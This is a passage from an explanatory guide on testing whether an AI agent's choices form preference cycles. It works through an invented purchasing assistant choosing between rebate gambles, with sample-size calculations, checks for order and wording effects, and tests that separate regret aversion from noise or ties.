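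Deliberately training a model to satisfy the axioms could create the same problem. Five gambles make only ten pairs, so a developer who trains and tests on the same set may teach the model ten answers and nothing else. Holding back a few pairs is not enough, because a model that has learned to choose A over B and B over C might infer A over C without having any preferences among gambles it has never seen. The tester should hold back whole options, so that every gamble in the test is new, and then try a different kind of choice, such as one between laptops.

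Success on one axiom may not carry over to another. In the portfolio experiments, the Llama model that learned to ignore irrelevant options became slightly less transitive.

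## How should one test an agent?

Testers should make their predictions before asking the questions, because a tester who looks at the answers first can nearly always find a cycle and a theory to explain it. A purchasing assistant serves as the example for each step. The assistant, its suppliers and its answers are invented, and real answers would be messier.

### Fix the agent and describe the options

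The tester first writes down what counts as the agent, including the exact version of the weights, the system prompt (the instructions that precede every request), the role, the temperature, whether the model may reason before answering, and what it remembers. The invented assistant is an open-weight model with the prompt "You buy laptops for the sales team", a temperature of 1, no reasoning and no memory of earlier questions.

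A model's deployment context can affect its answers more than the wording of the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the deployment context significantly shifted models' comparisons of countries in 37% of tests, while rewording the question did so in only 10%. A tester who mixes answers from the bare model and the deployed assistant may be combining the preferences of two different agents, which can look like inconsistency in one.

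A hosted model can also change during the test without the tester knowing. Chawla and colleagues used open-weight models partly to avoid this. Anyone testing a hosted model should repeat some of the first questions at the end to check whether the answers have changed.

The options need a full description, because an agent may guess at whatever is missing. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), details such as ratings, prices and nudges shifted some shopping agents' choices by more than 90 percentage points, compared with at most about 10 for people. So the five invented suppliers sell the same laptops at the same price, with the same ratings, warranty and delivery date. They differ only in their rebates, which depend on a public draw with three equally likely results that affects nothing else:

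| Supplier | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100 | €200 | €300 |
| B | €200 | €300 | €100 |
| C | €300 | €100 | €200 |
| D | €200 | €200 | €200 |
| E | €90 | €190 | €290 |

### Predict the cycle

A, B and C are the permuted gambles from regret theory with prizes a hundred times larger, and E always pays €10 less than A. The tester writes down what each rule predicts:

| Choice | Expected-utility maximiser | Regret-averse (signed square) | Chooses the more probable winner |
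|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | indifferent | A | B |
| B or C | indifferent | B | C |
| C or A | indifferent | C | A |
| A or E | A | A | A |
| B or E | B | E | B |
| C or E | C | C | E |

The question "A or E" checks whether the assistant is paying attention to the amounts. "B or E" is the most revealing question because only the regret-averse agent chooses E. B's three rebates are each €10 higher than E's, but they fall in different draws.

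D pays €200 for certain. An expected-utility maximiser may like or dislike certainty, but it must treat A, B and C alike when comparing them with D.

It is even better to test the explanation on a second set of options for which it also makes a prediction. Birnbaum and Bahra did this with sets of gambles that shared the same steps in prizes or probabilities. One participant chose in a cycle in 20 of 30 runs through a set in which the worst prize changed by $4 at each step. A rule of ignoring gaps of $4 but noticing a gap of $16 would explain this. But the participant usually chose consistently in another set with the same gaps, and no version of the rule fitted those choices. The explanation was therefore wrong, though the cycle may have been real.

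### Ask the questions

Five options make ten pairs. With two orders of presentation, four wordings and 50 samples of each, the test needs

10 × 2 × 4 × 50 = 4,000 questions,

or 400 per pair. Every question starts a new session, and the tester shuffles all 4,000 so that no pair falls mainly at one time. Instead of the suppliers' names, each question uses two random letters as labels, as Chawla and colleagues did.

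Two of the wordings present the rebates in a table with a column for each draw, and two describe them in sentences. In each format, one wording includes the question "Which offer do you choose?" and the other "Which offer should we take?"

A useful addition is a question that *should* change the answers. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests preferences among films, includes one wording about a film's fit with an audience instead of its merit, which is expected to produce a different ranking. For the assistant, a small extra batch could ask which offer pays more in draw 3. If the answers stay the same, the assistant is probably not reading the question.

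The tester should also count the refusals and unreadable answers for each pair. If the tester discards them, an agent that refuses only the hardest choices will look more decided than it is.

### Work out how many answers are enough

Suppose the assistant's true probability of choosing A over B is 60%. To have an 80% chance of telling this from 50%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the tester needs about

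n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 190 answers.

This number is for one link in the cycle, but all three links must pass. If each has an 80% chance of passing, all three will pass only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). For an 80% chance that all three pass, each link needs about a 93% chance.

| True share on each link | Answers per pair for one link | Answers per pair for all three |
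|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 1,170 |
| 60% | 190 | 290 |
| 70% | 47 | 68 |

Requiring every link to pass also protects against false alarms, because the cycle is then judged by its least certain link. The tester therefore does not need to correct for having run three tests.

Even when an agent's majority choices form a cycle, its answers could come from a mixture of rankings, as long as the three majority shares add up to 200% or less. If the true shares are each 60%, they add up to only 180%, so no number of answers would rule out a mixture. If they are each 70%, the total is 210%, and the tester needs about 510 answers per pair to have an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 200%.

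These calculations assume that the answers are independent, but at a temperature of zero they mostly are not, so 50 repeats may provide no more information than one. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* uses ten repeats at temperature zero for a different purpose, to check that the model gives the same answer at least 95% of the time.

Differences between wordings also limit precision. If an agent's share for a pair has a standard deviation of 10 points across wordings, the average over four wordings has a standard error of about 5 points, however many times each wording is sampled. The sampling error with 400 answers is only 2.5 points, so a tester with money left over should usually spend it on more wordings.

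### Look at each condition before pooling

The share of trials in which an agent chooses an option, pooled across all trials, may not show why the agent chose it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) points out that two models can both choose the long-term option 40% of the time, one because it responds to the time horizon and the other because it responds to where the option appears.

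Each of the eight combinations of order and wording has only 50 answers per pair, enough to detect a 70% share but not a 60% one. The tester therefore splits the assistant's answers by one factor at a time, first by order and then by format, which leaves 200 answers per pair in each group.

| Choice | Winner listed first | Winner listed second | Table | Sentences | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
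| A over B | 78% | 70% | 81% | 67% | 74% |
| B over C | 75% | 67% | 78% | 64% | 71% |
| C over A | 73% | 65% | 76% | 62% | 69% |
| Total | 2.26 | 2.02 | 2.35 | 1.93 | 2.14 |

"Winner" means the option named first in the row. The assistant leans towards the first offer, but the cycle runs in the same direction in both orders. If position were the only cause, the cycle would reverse in the second column. The cycle appears in both formats, but only the table format gives a total clearly above 2, so with sentences the assistant could be switching between several rankings.

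The remaining answers also fit regret aversion. The assistant chooses A over E 97% of the time and C over E 78% of the time. The most informative result is that it chooses E over B 64% of the time. Its choices between D and each of A, B and C are close to even.

If an agent has memory, the tester should also compare earlier sessions with later ones. One of Birnbaum and Bahra's participants answered 60 questions in perfect agreement with consistent rankings, then reversed all 60 answers in a later block. Pooling those two blocks would make a person with firm preferences look indifferent on every question.

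### Don't count cycles found by searching

The tester predicted the cycle among A, B and C, but five options contain ten triples. The assistant's majority choices form a cycle in four of them, compared with an average of 2.5 if it had tossed a coin for each pair. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* compares its count of cycles with the number expected from coin tosses and with the number in answers simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model. The simulation shows how many cycles noise around a single ranking would produce.

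Regret aversion also predicts the second of the four cycles, in which B beats C, C beats E and E beats B. The other two cycles depend on the assistant choosing B over D, which it did 51% of the time. When the tester asks that question 400 more times, the assistant chooses D 52% of the time and both cycles disappear.

If collecting a fresh sample is impractical, the tester can correct for the number of triples tested. With ten triples, dividing the 5% significance level by ten raises the majority each link needs from about 55% to about 57% of 400 answers. With 50 options there are 19,600 triples, and each link would need about 62%. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Ajayi and colleagues used for their tests on 100 sets of statements, is less strict. It limits the expected proportion of false findings among those the tester reports.

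### Change one thing at a time

The assistant seems to have a cycle in the direction that regret aversion predicts. The next step is to make some changes to the conditions that should remove the cycle if regret aversion is the cause, and other changes that should not affect the cycle. Where the table gives three percentages, they are for A over B, B over C and C over A.

| Change | Questions | Prediction from regret aversion | Invented result |
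|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draw for each supplier | 1,200 | cycle disappears | 51%, 49%, 52% |
| Draws listed in a different order | 1,200 | cycle remains | 73%, 72%, 68% |
| Bonus on the rejected offer | 960 | choice reverses at about €24 | reverses between €20 and €40 |
| A, B and C offered together | 600 | no favourite | 34% A, 32% B, 34% C |
| Swaps | 900 | accepts C for A, A for B and B for C | accepts 61% of these and 12% of the reverse swaps |
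| Reasoning switched on | 1,600 | none | 51%, 50%, 49% |

**Re-pairing.** The original questions already include a re-pairing test, since B and C pay the same amounts in different draws, and the assistant chooses E over B but C over E. The tester can also give each supplier its own draw, so that no two rebates belong to the same result. The cycle then disappears, so it must depend on which rebates are paid on the same result. The cycle remains when the tester reorders the columns, so the layout does not cause it.

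**The bonus.** If the assistant were merely breaking ties, €5 on the rejected offer should be enough to reverse its choice. An agent that follows the signed square has a much higher threshold. For a bonus b on offer B, it switches when

2(100 + b)² = (200 − b)²,

which gives b ≈ €24. The tester tries €5, €10, €20 and €40. Averaged over the three links, the share that keeps to the original choice falls from 71% with no bonus to 69%, 63%, 54% and 31%. Using several sizes is much more informative than using one, because it measures how strong the preference is.

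Offering all three options at once is another way to test for a mixture of rankings. An agent that draws a ranking and follows it takes the highest-ranked option available, so it can't choose an option more often from all three than from any pair that includes it. In the sentence format, that limits A to 38%, B to 33% and C to 36%. The assistant chooses them 35%, 32% and 33% of the time, so a mixture remains possible. In the table format, the three limits add up to 65%, so no mixture could produce the assistant's choices.

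The assistant accepts only 61% of the swaps it should want, probably because it is reluctant to change an order. It accepts 12% of the swaps it should refuse, about the same as the 10% it accepts when the new offer is identical. The evidence of a preference is therefore the difference between 61% and 12%.

**Reasoning.** When the assistant can reason, it works out that A, B and C are each worth €200 on average, and it chooses E over B only 3% of the time, down from 64%. The cycle appears only when the assistant can't reason, so the company may be able to avoid it by turning on reasoning in the settings.

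Reasoning can make a model's choices more or less consistent. Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each statement, from least to most attractive, and compared each version with the same alternative. A model passed if it chose each version at least as often as any less attractive one. Reasoning raised the pass rate from 25% to 58% for GPT-5.4-Nano and from 41% to 59% for GPT-5.4, but lowered it from 80% to 71% for GLM-4.5-Hybrid. The tester should therefore run the agent with the settings it will use in deployment.

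### Match the explanation to the result

Each rival explanation predicts at least one result that helps to separate it from the others:

| Explanation | Result that would separate it | Invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around one ranking | with more answers, at least one link falls to 50% or reverses | explains the two cycles that include D, but not A, B and C |
| Ties | a tiny bonus reverses the choice | no, the choice survives €10 |
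| Order bias | the cycle reverses when the listing order does | no, the cycle keeps its direction, and reversing the order moves each share by only 8 points |
| Several rankings | shares around the cycle total 2 or less in every condition, and choices from the full menu stay within the limits | possible with sentences, ruled out with tables |
| Regret aversion | the cycle has the predicted direction and disappears with separate draws | yes |
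| Changed state | choices are consistent within each state, and restoring the first state restores the first ranking | no, it has no memory and the repeated questions gave the same results |
| Genuine cycle with another cause | the cycle survives new samples, both orders, a small bonus and separate draws | no |

Regret aversion also produces a genuine cycle. The last row is for cycles that regret aversion can't explain, such as when an assistant chooses whichever laptop wins on two of three criteria. To test for that rule, the tester can make all three laptops weigh the same, which should turn two of the three comparisons into ties.

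More than one explanation can be true at once, as the order effect in the invented data shows. The tester's report should therefore state the conditions for each finding. When the assistant answers without reasoning and sees the rebates in a table, its choices form a cycle that regret aversion explains. When the rebates are described in sentences, the cause remains uncertain. Reporting only that the assistant "has intransitive preferences" would leave out most of what the company needs to know.

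### What access changes

If the tester can read the model's token probabilities, 80 questions (one for each combination of pair, order and wording) can replace the 4,000. Wasson and colleagues could do this with four commercial models even though the companies revealed only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, because the two labels accounted for nearly all the probability. They had to leave out Claude because its token probabilities were not available. Buchanan and Foster had to add together the probabilities of different tokens for the same label, such as "A" with and without a space before it.

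These probabilities have no sampling error, so even a share of 50.1% is a majority, though a trivial one. The tester should decide in advance how large a majority counts as a preference, say 55%. The absence of sampling error does not reduce the differences between wordings.

The tester reads these probabilities before the model does any reasoning, so they can be badly misleading if the prompt asks it to reason first. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model assigned the correct option, C, a probability of 0.904 when asked to answer directly. When told to reason first, it gave the first option 0.980 before it had done any reasoning, but it chose C again once it could finish reasoning. If the agent will reason when deployed, the tester should sample its finished answers.

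A tester with access only to the finished product may be unable to set the temperature or switch off memory. The best substitute is to use a new account for each block of questions and ask the same few questions at the start and end of every block to detect any change in the agent's answers.
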